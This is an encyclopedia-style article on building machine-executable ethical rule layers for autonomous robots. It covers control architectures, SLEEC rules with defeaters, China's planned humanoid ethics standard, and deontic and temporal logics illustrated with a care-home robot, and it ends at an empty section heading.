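# Machine-executable ethical rules and logic layers for controlling autonomous robots

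## Robots, control layers and ethical rules

A machine-executable ethical rule is a statement of what a robot must, must not or may do, in a form that software can apply while the robot runs. The statement itself is called a norm, whether it comes from law, professional ethics or custom. People follow norms such as "knock before you come in" after hearing them once, but a robot's motors respond only to quantities such as speed and torque, so an engineer has to build every connection between the sentence and the motors. One way to do this is to add a rule layer, which is software that is separate from the robot's ordinary control software and checks, changes or chooses the robot's actions according to explicit rules. Researchers have built rule layers for weapons, unmanned aircraft and care robots, mostly as prototypes. Where such a layer can go depends on how the rest of the robot's software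 is organized.

### From sensing to motion

Until about 1985, most researchers organised a mobile robot's software as a single chain. Sensors fed a world model, the robot's record of its surroundings. A planner used the model and a goal to work out a sequence of actions, which an execution program then carried out. According to Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and when one step failed, the robot carried on with the next. Researchers had to chase their robots to press the emergency stop. Rodney Brooks and others instead dropped plans and connected sensors almost directly to motors. Their robots were quick but stored very little, so a robot with ultrasonic sensors could drive into a wall it had detected a moment earlier if the echo bounced away.

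Around 1990 at least three groups independently arrived at a compromise with three layers that run at the same time but at different speeds. At the bottom, a reactive controller runs feedback loops such as "follow this wall" or "go through this doorway". It keeps almost no memory, and each pass through the loop has to finish within a short, fixed time. Above it, an executive, which Gat calls the "sequencer", selects which of these behaviours to run, keeps a record of what has happened so far, and switches to another behaviour when one fails. The third layer, the planner, searches through possible futures. This search is slow, so the executive may change behaviours several times before the planner returns an answer.

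Gat's worked example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot a foot across that competed in a 1993 contest. Alfred had a map of a maze but no information about its position in it, and had to find a coffeepot and deliver it. The controller constantly ran a safety routine that backed the robot up after a collision, stopped it if an obstacle was very close, slowed it if one was further off, and otherwise sped it up gradually. The executive kept Alfred moving along the walls and recorded each turn. The planner compared the turns with the map until only one position fitted, then worked out a route. Alfred was the only robot to finish the event. Its safety routine used only distances and collisions, with nothing about coffeepots or places. A rule about bedrooms and residents is difficult to apply for the same reason, since its terms belong to the upper layers but the motion it is supposed to govern is produced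 by the controller.

Robots in 2026 still divide control into layers, though neural networks now do much of the work. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) describes a humanoid in which a slow layer interprets scenes and language, a middle layer sets target positions for every joint 200 times a second, and a fast layer handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second. The fast layer is a neural network trained on over 1,000 hours of human movement, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

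The form of the data passed between control layers greatly affects how easily it can be checked. Helix 02's slow layer passes down "latents", strings of numbers that the next network has learned to use but no person can read. Other robots pass more legible data. In one design surveyed in *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a planner picks a point in the camera image twice a second, and a faster network turns that point into a path of waypoints. The survey concludes that latents carry more information but are opaque to monitoring, whereas a program can check text, paths and waypoints. For example, a rule layer can compare a waypoint, but not a latent, with a floor plan to find whether it lies inside somebody's bedroom.

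### Where a rule layer can sit

A rule layer can sit between a robot's planner and its motors, where it checks each planned action and blocks or changes any that break a rule. Ronald Arkin's 2009 ethical governor, a design for autonomous weapons, works this way.

The ethical layer can also surround the whole system, using its own sources of evidence to evaluate everything the robot's software proposes. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) proposes a similar design, in which the robot's software sends its options to an "ethical arbiter". Separate programs, each responsible for one ethical feature of the situation, turn information about the options into logical or numerical statements. The arbiter reasons over these statements and returns a verdict. One advantage is that engineers can verify the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy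 of the evidence. Dennis and Fisher leave open whether the arbiter may also request new plans. This matters because most of the systems they reviewed could only veto or rank what the underlying software had already suggested.

Finally, the rules can go inside the planner, so that it never completes a forbidden plan and can search for an acceptable way to reach the same goal. How well this works depends on the planner, and many planners are now language models, which receive their rules as text.

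Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Agentic AI*, tested a language-model planner that divided a job among several robots. They independently varied how much information the planner received about the robots' skills and the rules of the job, and whether a fixed program checked each step immediately before sending it to a robot. One rule was that a four-legged carrier may not leave until a humanoid has finished loading it. Better information improved the plans considerably, but more than 20% of the steps sent out were still invalid. With the checker, the figure fell to 0%, both for a simulated drone and ground vehicle and for the physical humanoid and its carrier. The rules concerned feasibility and order and had no ethical content, and a checker of this kind catches only the faults that its conditions describe. Still, the result supports Qin and colleagues' view that the check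 on commands is "best placed outside the model" that proposes them.

A rule layer farther from the planner and nearer the motors has less time to reason, because it must answer before the robot moves. A program that advises a committee can take minutes, but one meant to prevent a collision has only a fraction of a second. Dennis and Fisher observe that most of the systems they reviewed made some compromise on real-time reasoning.

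### Asimov's laws and the first proposals

The best-known rules for robots are the three laws in a 1942 short story by Isaac Asimov. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless doing so would break the First. The Third requires it to protect itself as far as the other two allow. The philosopher James Moor points out in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that the First Law, applied thoroughly, might oblige a household robot to leave home and roam the world preventing harm, or to obstruct its owner's plans because most plans involve some risk.

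Engineers began to treat the laws as a design problem in the 1990s. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, examined their implications for information technology. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, tried to build part of the First Law into a planner. In one of their examples, a software agent ordered to free disk space deletes irreplaceable files because the order did not exclude them.

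Weld and Etzioni's remedy was to give the planner standing conditions alongside its goal. No action in the plan may make a condition labelled "dont-disturb" false if it was true at the start. For example, the condition might be that every file is either on the backup tape or still on the disk. Before adding an action to the plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each condition. If they clash, the planner can still add the action if the effect already held at the start, because the action then does no new damage. If the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, the planner can prevent those circumstances. It can also make the effect harmless, in this case by copying the file to tape first. Otherwise it drops the action and looks for another. A weaker label, "restore", allows the agent to make a condition false along the way, provided that the condition is true again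 by the end. Human orders override "restore" conditions but never "dont-disturb" ones.

Under this definition, "dont-disturb" conditions can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. Checking them also takes little computation. But the scheme assumes, as Weld and Etzioni acknowledge, that the agent has complete and correct information about the starting situation, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has a predictable effect. None of these assumptions holds in a building full of people. The planner also uses a list of conditions in place of a general concept of harm, so it avoids only the harms that somebody thought to list.

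They were even more wary of the other half of the First Law, which forbids allowing harm through inaction. They feared that an agent with that duty might refuse useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

Proposals for physical robots came in the following decade. Researchers held a first symposium on machine ethics in 2005. In 2006, Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues proposed that robots should take only actions they can prove permissible in a formal logic, and Arkin's governor followed.

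### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

Norms come in three basic kinds. An obligation states what an agent must do, a prohibition what it must not do, and a permission what it may do. A prohibition on entering a room is equivalent to an obligation to stay out. On the simplest reading, an agent may do whatever no rule prohibits, which includes any action the rule writers overlooked. On a stricter reading, an agent may do only what somebody has given it permission to do, so a robot built this way may be idle much of the time.

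A rule layer can enforce a prohibition, such as a "dont-disturb" condition, by blocking actions that would violate it. An obligation requires an action that the planner may never have proposed, so a layer that can only veto actions cannot make the robot perform it.

Moor's essay is also the usual starting point for a different question, namely what it means to call a machine ethical at all. An implicit ethical agent, in Moor's terms, is a machine whose designers built ethical considerations, typically safety or security, into the way it works. A cash machine that pays out the right amount is one example, and an aircraft's ground-proximity warning is another. Alfred's safety routine would count as well. An explicit ethical agent identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what it should do, adjusting general principles to the case and resolving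 conflicts between them. Moor puts Asimov's robots in this class. (The scheme has two further classes: machines whose actions merely have ethical effects, down to a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time, and full ethical agents, which have consciousness and free will as human adults do.)

Most rule layers do not fit neatly into the category of implicit or explicit agents. They hold their rules as explicit statements, and some can report which rule led to a decision, but many apply a fixed list of rules in a fixed way without interpreting them. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, concedes that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree.

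### Three rules for a care home

Consider a robot that patrols the corridors of a care home, carries things and answers calls. The staff give it three rules:

- R1: Do not enter a resident's room without consent.
- R2: If a resident may have fallen, go to them at once.
- R3: If you have entered without consent, tell the resident so.

R1 is a prohibition that stops applying when the resident consents. A resident who says "come in" allows the robot to enter but does not require it to. R2 is an obligation of the kind that worried Weld and Etzioni, because the robot can break it by doing nothing. R3 is also an obligation, but it takes effect only after the robot has done what R1 forbids. All three can apply within a minute. For example, the robot might detect a thud behind a closed door at three in the morning and get no answer when it calls out. R2 then requires it to enter, but R1 forbids this.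 If it enters, R3 requires it to give the resident an explanation.

A new member of staff could work from these sentences as written, but a robot could not. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* that "for machines we need algorithms". It takes six steps to get from R1 to the movement of the robot's wheels, and engineers may add a seventh, in which they try to prove that the result is correct.

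| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Somebody writes the rule down | The sentence omits cases that people take for granted, such as a fire |
| An engineer gives it a formal meaning | The formula covers consent given last week, which the staff never intended |
| Software links its words to sensor data | The robot registers a cough as "yes" |
| The rule layer weighs it against other rules | R1 and R2 conflict and nothing ranks them |
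| The rule layer allows, blocks or replaces an action | The veto arrives late, or a command reaches the motors by another route |
| The controller moves the robot | The robot rolls over the threshold while braking |
| Engineers prove that the system obeys the rule | The proof concerns a model that differs from the real robot or building |

Dennis and Fisher distinguish stating rules that fail to reflect people's values from programming well-stated rules incorrectly. Testing the program against its rules can expose only the second error. Charisi and colleagues add that programmers can implement a general term, if at all, only by restricting it to one preferably clear interpretation, because nobody can list in advance every sense it takes in context. "Consent" in R1 might cover a nod, a standing arrangement with the family, or the silence of somebody who is asleep, so the programmer will have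 to choose one interpretation.

In the lower control layers, the problems are mostly physical. Qin and colleagues cite a system that succeeded in 65.0% of trials when a simulator supplied complete information about the scene, and in 22.5% when it had only camera images. The trials tested ordinary robot tasks, so the figures do not apply to detecting a fall or a refusal, but a rule layer that relies on the same cameras has the same weakness. Qin and colleagues also warn that a valid command can still fail in execution, and that a request to stop does not guarantee that the robot has stopped. A rule layer that blocks the robot at a resident's door therefore needs a sensor reading to confirm that the robot is still in the corridor.

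## Turning ethical principles into testable rules

A rule for a care-home robot such as "Do not enter a resident's room without consent" does not cover fires, falls or residents who cannot answer. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers have developed a procedure for finding such omissions before anyone programs the robot. It produces SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural) rules of the form "when X then do Y, unless Z, in which case do W". Z is a defeater, a condition that cancels the rule or replaces what the rule requires.

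### From principles to rules

Beverley Townsend and colleagues published the procedure in 2022. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) summarises it in four steps. A group of ethicists, lawyers and people who know the setting first picks out the broad principles that matter there, such as privacy or autonomy. The group then lists what the robot can do and writes a preliminary rule. Finally, it looks for conflicts between the rule and the robot's capabilities, resolves them and refines the rule, repeating this until it finds no more.

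The list of capabilities makes the principles concrete. A robot that can open curtains can expose somebody to the street, and a group can write a testable rule about that, which it can't do for "respect for privacy" in general. In Townsend's worked example, set in a nursing home, the preliminary rule is that the robot opens the curtains when a resident tells it to. This respects the resident's wishes, but the resident may be undressed, so the group adds a defeater that makes the robot leave the curtains closed and explain why. Under a second defeater, the robot opens the curtains after all if the resident is highly distressed.

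De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, followed this procedure to produce nine rules for a humanoid robot that coaches diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Beside each clause, they noted which principles it serves and which it sacrifices. One rule has the robot refuse food between meals and explain why. They noted that this prevents harm and supports the diet but sacrifices the patient's dignity and autonomy. If the patient's glucose is low, a defeater has the robot give an approved snack and inform the nurse. The rule writers weighed dignity against health in advance and fixed the result in the order of the clauses, so the robot never weighs them itself.

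### The grammar of a SLEEC rule

A program can process these rules only if everyone writes them the same way. In *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) describe a small language for this that they designed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. These experts preferred "unless" to the programmer's "if-then-else", mainly because it made rules with several exceptions ("defeaters") easier to read.

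A rule file begins with definitions. An event is something that happens at a particular moment, such as an alarm sounding. A measure is a value the robot can look up at any time. It may be a yes or no, a number, or a point on a scale such as light, moderate and strong. A constant is a fixed setting, such as a deadline set for each site. Each rule names a triggering event, sometimes with a condition on the measures, and states what must or must not follow.

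Responses can have deadlines. In Yaman and colleagues' example, a firefighting drone that starts filming with a person nearby must sound an alarm within two seconds, because a later warning might come after the recording had violated the person's privacy. An "otherwise" clause provides a fallback, so the drone flies home if the loudspeaker is broken.

A prohibition must have a time limit, because otherwise it would disable the action permanently. The language therefore cannot express the care home's consent rule as the staff wrote it. A version that fits would be "when the robot reaches a resident's door, then it must not enter within ten minutes, unless the resident consents". This is weaker than the original, because the ban lapses after ten minutes until something triggers it again.

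The language also has no construction for permission. The nearest equivalent is a defeater with no response after it. In another of the drone rules, the drone is not required to respond to bystanders when the temperature is above 35°C, which suggests a fire, so it may film them freely.

### Which "unless" wins

De Sanctis and colleagues state that a program reads the defeaters from top to bottom and that the last one to hold takes priority. Their software adds a qualification: a defeater counts only if every defeater above it holds as well. This follows from Troquard and colleagues' analysis, in which each "unless" modifies the response immediately before it and not the rule as a whole. (The same analysis underlies their translation of SLEEC rules into classical logic.)

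The qualification can reverse what a rule does. Suppose that the care home's staff combine their rules about consent and falls:

- When the robot has an errand in a resident's room, then wait outside,
- unless the resident consents, in which case enter,
- unless the resident may have fallen, in which case enter at once and call a nurse.

On the nested reading, the last line applies only if the resident has also consented, so the robot would stay in the corridor while a resident lay unconscious. Most people would expect the line to apply whenever somebody may have fallen. If the staff notice the problem, they can change the second line to "unless the resident consents or may have fallen". In Yaman and colleagues' language, they can also put curly brackets around clauses to show which requirement a defeater applies to.

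De Sanctis and colleagues' running example, rule S2, shows the same effect in a published rule. It applies during training sessions:

- If the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case offer encouragement,
- unless the robot has already encouraged the patient, in which case ask on the tablet screen what the patient wants,
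- unless the exercises have caused a physical problem, in which case announce that the session is suspended and alert a nurse.

Here is what the rule requires for a patient who has stopped moving in three different situations:

| Situation | Too few repetitions? | Already encouraged? | Physical problem? | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops early for the first time | Yes | No | No | Encourage the patient |
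| Stops early again, with a sore knee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Suspend the session and alert a nurse |
| Finishes the set, with a sore knee | No | No | Yes | Show the next exercise after one minute |

A human coach might give the first two responses. In the third situation, the patient has done every repetition, so the first defeater fails and the program never reaches the clause about physical problems.

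De Sanctis and colleagues deliberately had the robot encourage patients before checking for physical trouble, so that it could tell low motivation from injury and would not interrupt sessions needlessly. They add that the robot's ordinary software, not the ethical rules, should deal with severe problems. This is a reasonable defence of the order for patients who stop early, but it does not cover a patient who finishes in pain, because that patient never needs encouragement and a moderately sore knee may not count as severe.

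Their mealtime rule has a similar structure. The robot alerts a nurse to a risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar) only if the patient is asleep and in the REM stage. If a patient with the same risk is awake but not yet ready to eat, the robot reminds them about the meal.

### What four experts found

De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed four academics one at a time about the rules, revising them along the way. For each rule, they asked whether it would prevent or reduce unethical behaviour, whether it was matched to the right principles, and whether it was correctly labelled as social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. At the end they asked what was missing. The experts generally judged the rules correct and effective and suggested small wording changes. One proposed adding a rule that the robot should encourage a patient who complains of being tired, unless the patient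 prefers to exercise in silence.

The main disagreement was about a rule for sharing a patient's training or medical data. The robot shares the data on request unless the patient has not consented or the requester is not authorised, in which case it refuses and explains why. De Sanctis and colleagues had listed the refusal under autonomy. One expert objected that it expresses a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy, while two others thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The researchers sided with the first expert and changed the entry.

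The robot does the same thing under either description, but the dispute would matter as soon as somebody revised the rule. Suppose a patient wants a friend to see the data but the clinic has not authorised the friend. Under the rule, the robot must refuse. This may be correct if the clause is meant to comply with the law, but if it is meant to let patients decide, it needs another defeater.

De Sanctis and colleagues chose the four experts partly for convenience. All four worked in computing-related fields and had published on SLEEC rules, so they were well placed to judge whether the rules were well formed, but a nurse or a patient might have been more likely to ask about the sore knee.

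One rule still seems to contain a mistake after the review. At the start of a session, the robot closes the door for a patient who wants privacy. If the room is too warm, it is supposed to ask whether it may leave the door open. But the published rule ends with another defeater, under which the robot does nothing if it has not asked for permission, so it never asks. Presumably the defeater was meant to apply when the robot has already asked. Three of the four experts had suggested or adjusted parts of this rule. Tests of the enforcement software could not expose the mistake because they took their expected answers from the same rules.

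### Finding conflicts, redundancies and gaps

Programs can catch some faults that reviewers miss. Troquard and colleagues mention two early tools from 2023. SLEECVAL, by Yaman and colleagues, detects conflicting and redundant rules. A tool by Feng and colleagues also looks for "concerns" and is meant to help experts as they write the rules.

Two rules conflict if some situation makes it impossible to obey both. For example, the ten-minute ban on entering without consent can conflict with a second rule, "when the robot hears a thud, then it must enter within one minute". Each rule is sensible alone, but they conflict if the robot reaches the door at 3:00, gets no answer, and hears a thud at 3:01. The second rule then requires it to enter by 3:02, while the first forbids this until 3:10. A checking program searches for sequences of events like this one, and the rule writers can then add a defeater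 to the ban.

A rule is redundant if the robot can never break it while obeying the others. One of the drone rules requires an alarm when filming starts near a person, and another requires the same alarm within two seconds. Any drone that obeys the second also obeys the first. Redundancy does no direct harm, but it can mislead people who edit the rules, because deleting or relaxing one rule may have no effect.

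Yaman and colleagues automate both checks. Their software translates the rules into tock-CSP, a notation for describing timed processes, and passes the result to a model checker, a program that searches every reachable state of a model. The findings go back to the lawyers and ethicists, who revise the rules and rerun the checks as often as necessary. Yaman and colleagues applied the framework to the firefighting drone and to a robot that helps people dress. They chose tock-CSP partly because engineers can reuse it later to check the robot's design against the rules.

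A checker can detect only the contradictions that someone has defined for it. A program treats opening a door and closing it as two unrelated names, so De Sanctis and colleagues had to add a condition that the robot must never have both obligations at once. Their tools also check for rules that nothing can trigger and for rules that set the same quantity to different values.

Such checks would probably not have found the mistake in the rule about the warm room. When the program tests the rules at random, it treats "the robot has asked for permission" as an input that may be true or false. In runs where the input is true, the clause requiring the robot to ask works normally. The program doesn't include the fact that the input can become true only if the robot asks.

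Rules can also defeat each other's purpose without logically contradicting each other. Yaman and colleagues give an alternative rule under which the drone flies home when somebody is nearby, to avoid sounding an alarm close to a person. Another rule forbids it to fly home for five minutes after an alarm. If both were in force along with the two-second rule, the drone could obey all three by sounding the alarm, hovering near the person for five minutes and then leaving. The alarm would still have sounded close to the person, which the first rule was meant to prevent.

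Gaps are harder to find than conflicts, because a missing rule leaves nothing to compare. People can address this by describing an outcome that should never happen, such as "a patient with a sore knee is shown another exercise". A program can then search for a case in which the robot obeys every rule and the outcome still happens. For rule S2, it would find the case of the patient who finished the set. This method works only for outcomes that somebody has thought to describe.

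### China's planned standard for humanoid robots

Official rules for robots now provide a harder test of the method. *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (MIIT, 2026), a notice from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology dated 2 December, invites comments until 9 December on plans for nine mandatory national standards. One covers the ethical design of humanoid robots. The notice concerns whether to begin the projects, so the binding wording is still to come. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the fullest account of the plans. The ethics standard would cover humanoids in homes, elderly care, childcare and public services, so it could apply to a humanoid version of the care-home robot.

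Several of the planned clauses already resemble SLEEC rules, though each leaves something open:

| Planned clause | A possible rule | What the drafters would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| The robot keeps indicating that it is a robot while switched on | When the robot starts up, show a label within one second; if the label fails, switch off | Whether a light or text is enough, or the robot must speak |
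| One touch turns off its emotional mode | When the user presses the control, end the mode within one second | Which behaviours belong to the mode |
| It deletes stored data within a time limit | When the robot stores a recording, delete it within a set number of days | The number of days |
| It protects privacy automatically in private settings | When the robot enters a private setting, turn off the camera | Which settings are private |
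| The user actively confirms intimate physical contact | When the robot is about to make intimate contact, ask first, and do not touch without a yes | Which contact is intimate |

The first three are the easiest, because the robot's own software can register the events. A label that works for most people would not work for a blind resident, so the first clause may need a defeater. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) describes separate guidelines on robot research that call for "easily identifiable markers", which suggests a visible sign. The standard would also require a unique, tamper-proof code on every robot. An inspector can check this without any rule layer.

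The clauses on privacy and contact have the right form, but their main terms are difficult to define. A robot can recognise a bathroom from a floor plan, but a resident may also undress in the living room. Lifting somebody out of bed requires close contact that most people would not call intimate, but washing the same person might count as intimate contact. A resident with dementia may need help with both and be unable to confirm either.

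Writing the clauses as rules also exposes possible conflicts between them. Stan (2026) reports in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* that the standard would make it possible to trace responsibility for ethical incidents. But if the robot must delete recordings within 30 days and an investigation begins on day 40, the evidence will be gone. The obvious defeater is "unless somebody has reported an incident", though it fails if nobody reports the incident in time. A camera that turns off in the bathroom cannot detect a fall there, so either the privacy clause would need a defeater for emergencies or the robot would need another sensor.

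The hardest clause to turn into a testable rule would limit "excessive emotional companionship", in the wording of The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026). No single event triggers it, because emotional dependence develops over weeks or months. Two hours of conversation a day might also be good for one resident but replace another's contact with family.

An engineer could substitute a measurable rule, such as "when the robot has talked with a resident for two hours in a day, then suggest calling a relative". A program can test this easily, but the rule covers only how long they talk. A robot that chats for ten minutes and then pleads with the resident not to leave would satisfy it. The rule would also interrupt a robot keeping a bereaved resident company through a bad night.

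The planned ban on inducing users to become emotionally dependent is somewhat easier to convert into a testable rule, because it concerns the robot's behaviour. Experts could list forbidden acts, such as telling a resident that the robot will be lonely, or asking the resident to stay when a conversation is ending. Their list would be incomplete, like Weld and Etzioni's list of conditions.

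## Logics for duties, exceptions and time

A program can draw conclusions from a rule only after somebody gives the rule a formal meaning. The SLEEC layout, "when X then do Y, unless Z", does not specify what a robot should do after breaking the rule, or how long "do Y" may take. Ordinary logic is awkward for duties because it deals with statements that are true or false, whereas a duty still holds when somebody ignores it. Logicians have built several alternatives, and each makes some rules easy to write and others difficult.

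### Standard deontic logic

Deontic logic adds operators for obligation, prohibition and permission to ordinary logic. McNamara and Prakken's *Introduction* traces the academic field to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The textbook version, standard deontic logic, has one basic operator, O, where O(p) means that the statement p ought to be true. A prohibition is O(¬p), where ¬ means "not". A permission is ¬O(¬p), the absence of a prohibition.

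The operator gets its meaning from possible worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. In some of these worlds, called ideal, everyone does what they ought to do. O(p) is true if p is true in every ideal world. "The robot ought not to enter without consent" therefore means that the robot does not enter without consent in any ideal world, even if it does in the actual world.

Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre (2019), in *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning*, give the logic's two axioms, in which → means "if ... then":

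- Axiom K: O(p → q) → (O(p) → O(q)). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be the case, then q ought to be the case too.
- Axiom D: O(p) → ¬O(¬p). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

Under a further rule, every statement that logic can prove is obligatory, so the robot has a duty to be either in the room or not in it. The textbook chapter *Deontic Logic* questions whether a logical truth can be the content of an obligation, but such duties are harmless in a robot because it cannot break them.

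### Chisholm's paradox in the care home

A more damaging problem concerns contrary-to-duty obligations, the duties that arise because somebody has broken another duty. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm described it in 1963, and the care home's rules reproduce it. R1 forbids an entry without consent, and R3 requires the robot to report one. The staff would also take for granted that a robot that has stayed out should not report an entry. Let e stand for "the robot enters without consent" and a for "the robot reports an entry", and suppose that the robot has gone in:

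| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | O(¬e) | R1 |
| 2 | O(¬e → ¬a) | The rule against false reports |
| 3 | e → O(a) | R3 |
| 4 | e | The robot has entered |
| 5 | O(¬e → ¬a) → (O(¬e) → O(¬a)) | Axiom K |
| 6 | O(¬e) → O(¬a) | Lines 2 and 5 |
| 7 | O(¬a) | Lines 1 and 6 |
| 8 | O(a) | Lines 3 and 4 |
| 9 | O(a) → ¬O(¬a) | Axiom D |
| 10 | ¬O(¬a) | Lines 8 and 9; contradicts line 7 |

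The robot both ought and ought not to report the entry, although no member of staff would see a conflict in the rules. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every statement, so a program could then derive a duty for the robot to do anything.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* uses the example of a broken promise to explain why the obvious repairs fail. Dropping axiom D removes the formal contradiction between lines 7 and 8, but together they still make every action obligatory. The logic also yields O(¬e ∧ a), where ∧ means "and". Under this formula, the robot ought to stay out and report that it went in, a result philosophers call the pragmatic oddity.

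Rewording the premises does not help, because each reworded rule already follows from another premise and so adds nothing. If R3 becomes O(e → a), the contradiction disappears, but the new formula follows from R1 alone, because no ideal world contains an unauthorised entry. For the same reason, R1 implies that it ought to be that if the robot enters, it sings. If the rule against false reports becomes ¬e → O(¬a), it follows from the fact that the robot has entered.

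### Dyadic, defeasible and input/output logics

Dyadic deontic logic replaces O(p) with O(p/q), "p ought to be the case, given q". In the version that Benzmüller and colleagues use, the philosopher Lennart Åqvist's system E, worlds are not just ideal or otherwise but ranked from better to worse. O(p/q) is true if p holds in all the best worlds in which q holds. The care home's ranking might be:

| Rank | Enters without consent? | Reports an entry? |
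|---|---|---|
| Best | No | No |
| Middle | Yes | Yes |
| Worst | Yes | No |
| Worst | No | Yes |

The robot stays out in the best world overall, so R1 is true. In the best of the worlds where it enters, it reports entering, so O(a/e) is also true, and there is no contradiction.

The drawback is that O(a/e) and e together do not imply O(a). The best world overall is still the one with no entry and no report, so an unconditional query about what the robot ought to do returns "do not report". The software has to select which facts to treat as given.

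José Carmo and Andrew Jones worked out a way to do this. In their logic, a conditional duty becomes an "actual" obligation once its condition is fixed and the robot can still either do or omit what it requires. The logic also keeps "ideal" obligations, so the robot ideally ought to have stayed out and said nothing, but actually ought to report. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that it is unclear which kind of obligation should guide action. Actual obligations seem the natural choice for a robot, but Carmo and Jones count a fact as fixed partly on the basis of what the agent has decided. A robot that had decided to enter could therefore treat the entry as settled and start preparing its report before going in. To prevent this, its software would have to consult the ideal obligations before making the decision.

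Defeasible logic instead lets a conclusion stand unless there are stronger reasons against it. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argues that reasoning about norms generally works this way. Each care-home rule becomes a statement about what normally follows from an established fact. Since the robot has entered, the rule against false reports does not apply, and the only conclusion about reporting is that the robot should report. When two applicable rules conflict, a priority between them decides which one prevails.

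Someone has to supply those priorities. A new fact can also overturn an earlier conclusion, which never happens in classical logic. A robot that was forbidden to enter at 3:00 may be obliged to enter at 3:01 because it heard a thud, so the rule layer has to repeat its reasoning whenever the facts change.

David Makinson and Leendert van der Torre developed input/output logic, which represents each norm as a pair of a condition and a duty. These pairs are neither true nor false. The logic takes facts as input and produces obligations as output. The care home's pairs are (always, ¬e), (¬e, ¬a) and (e, a). With e as the input, the simplest operation produces ¬e and a, but not ¬a, because ¬e is not among the facts.

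This output is consistent, but it still has the pragmatic oddity, since it requires the robot both to stay out and to report an entry. A more powerful operation feeds each duty back in as a fact, which allows chains of duties. Here it would feed in ¬e, produce ¬a and bring back the conflict. The designer can prevent this by discarding any norm that the facts already violate, but has to choose both the operation and the constraint. Standard theorem provers also work on formulas with truth values, and Benzmüller and colleagues reported only first experiments with input/output logic in theirs.

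### Writing R1 and R2 in temporal logic

None of these logics represents time, but R2 requires the robot to go "at once". Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a run, a sequence of states, one for each time step. G(p) means that p holds in every state from now on, F(p) that it holds eventually, and X(p) that it holds in the next state. "p U q" means that p holds until q does, and that q must hold at some point. "p W q" means the same, except that q may never hold, in which case p holds for ever.

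R1 becomes G(enter → consent), which means that consent must be in force whenever the robot crosses the threshold. The formula "¬enter W consent" would only keep the robot out until the resident first consents, so a single "yes" would let it enter at any time afterwards.

R2 could be written as G(fall → F(inside)), where "fall" means that the resident may have fallen. This formula sets no deadline, so a robot that arrives a week later satisfies it. G(fall → X(inside)) requires the robot to be in the room at the next time step, which is impossible if it is at the far end of the corridor. To set a deadline such as 60 seconds, engineers usually use metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to the operators.

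If a resident may have fallen and never answers, no run satisfies both rules. The usual fix is to write the exception into R1's condition, so that the rule becomes G((enter ∧ ¬fall) → consent).

LTL has no operator for obligation. A formula is either true or false of a run, and one entry without consent makes G(enter → consent) false whatever the robot does next. Governatori argues that LTL may therefore be unsuitable for norms, and illustrates this with an invented privacy law. The law forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but destroying the information unread compensates for a violation. It also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector has permission to collect personal information.

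Governatori translated "forbidden" as "never happens" and, because permission is the absence of a prohibition, "permitted" as "eventually happens". In the test case, an organisation with no court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information. Every formula is true in this case, yet about a dozen legal professionals agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

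Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the fault lies in the translation, because "permitted" and "will eventually happen" mean different things. They write three LTL formulas that sort every possible run into compliant, weakly compliant and violating. The same method works for R1 and R3. Let w stand for a wrongful entry, enter ∧ ¬consent:

| Kind of run | Formula |
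|---|---|
| Compliant: no wrongful entry | G(¬w) |
| Weakly compliant: the robot reports every wrongful entry | F(w) ∧ G(w → F(tell)) |
| Violating: some wrongful entry goes unreported | F(w ∧ ¬F(tell)) |

Governatori had anticipated this answer and considered it useless, because people must first work out which runs are legal and the formulas only record the result. For a care home with a few stable rules, this seems a minor problem, since engineers can do the work once, in advance. It matters more when one rule depends on what another permits. If a cleaning robot may enter whatever rooms the patrol robot may enter, somebody has to rewrite the cleaning robot's formula each time the patrol robot's rules change.

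### A traffic law as a formula

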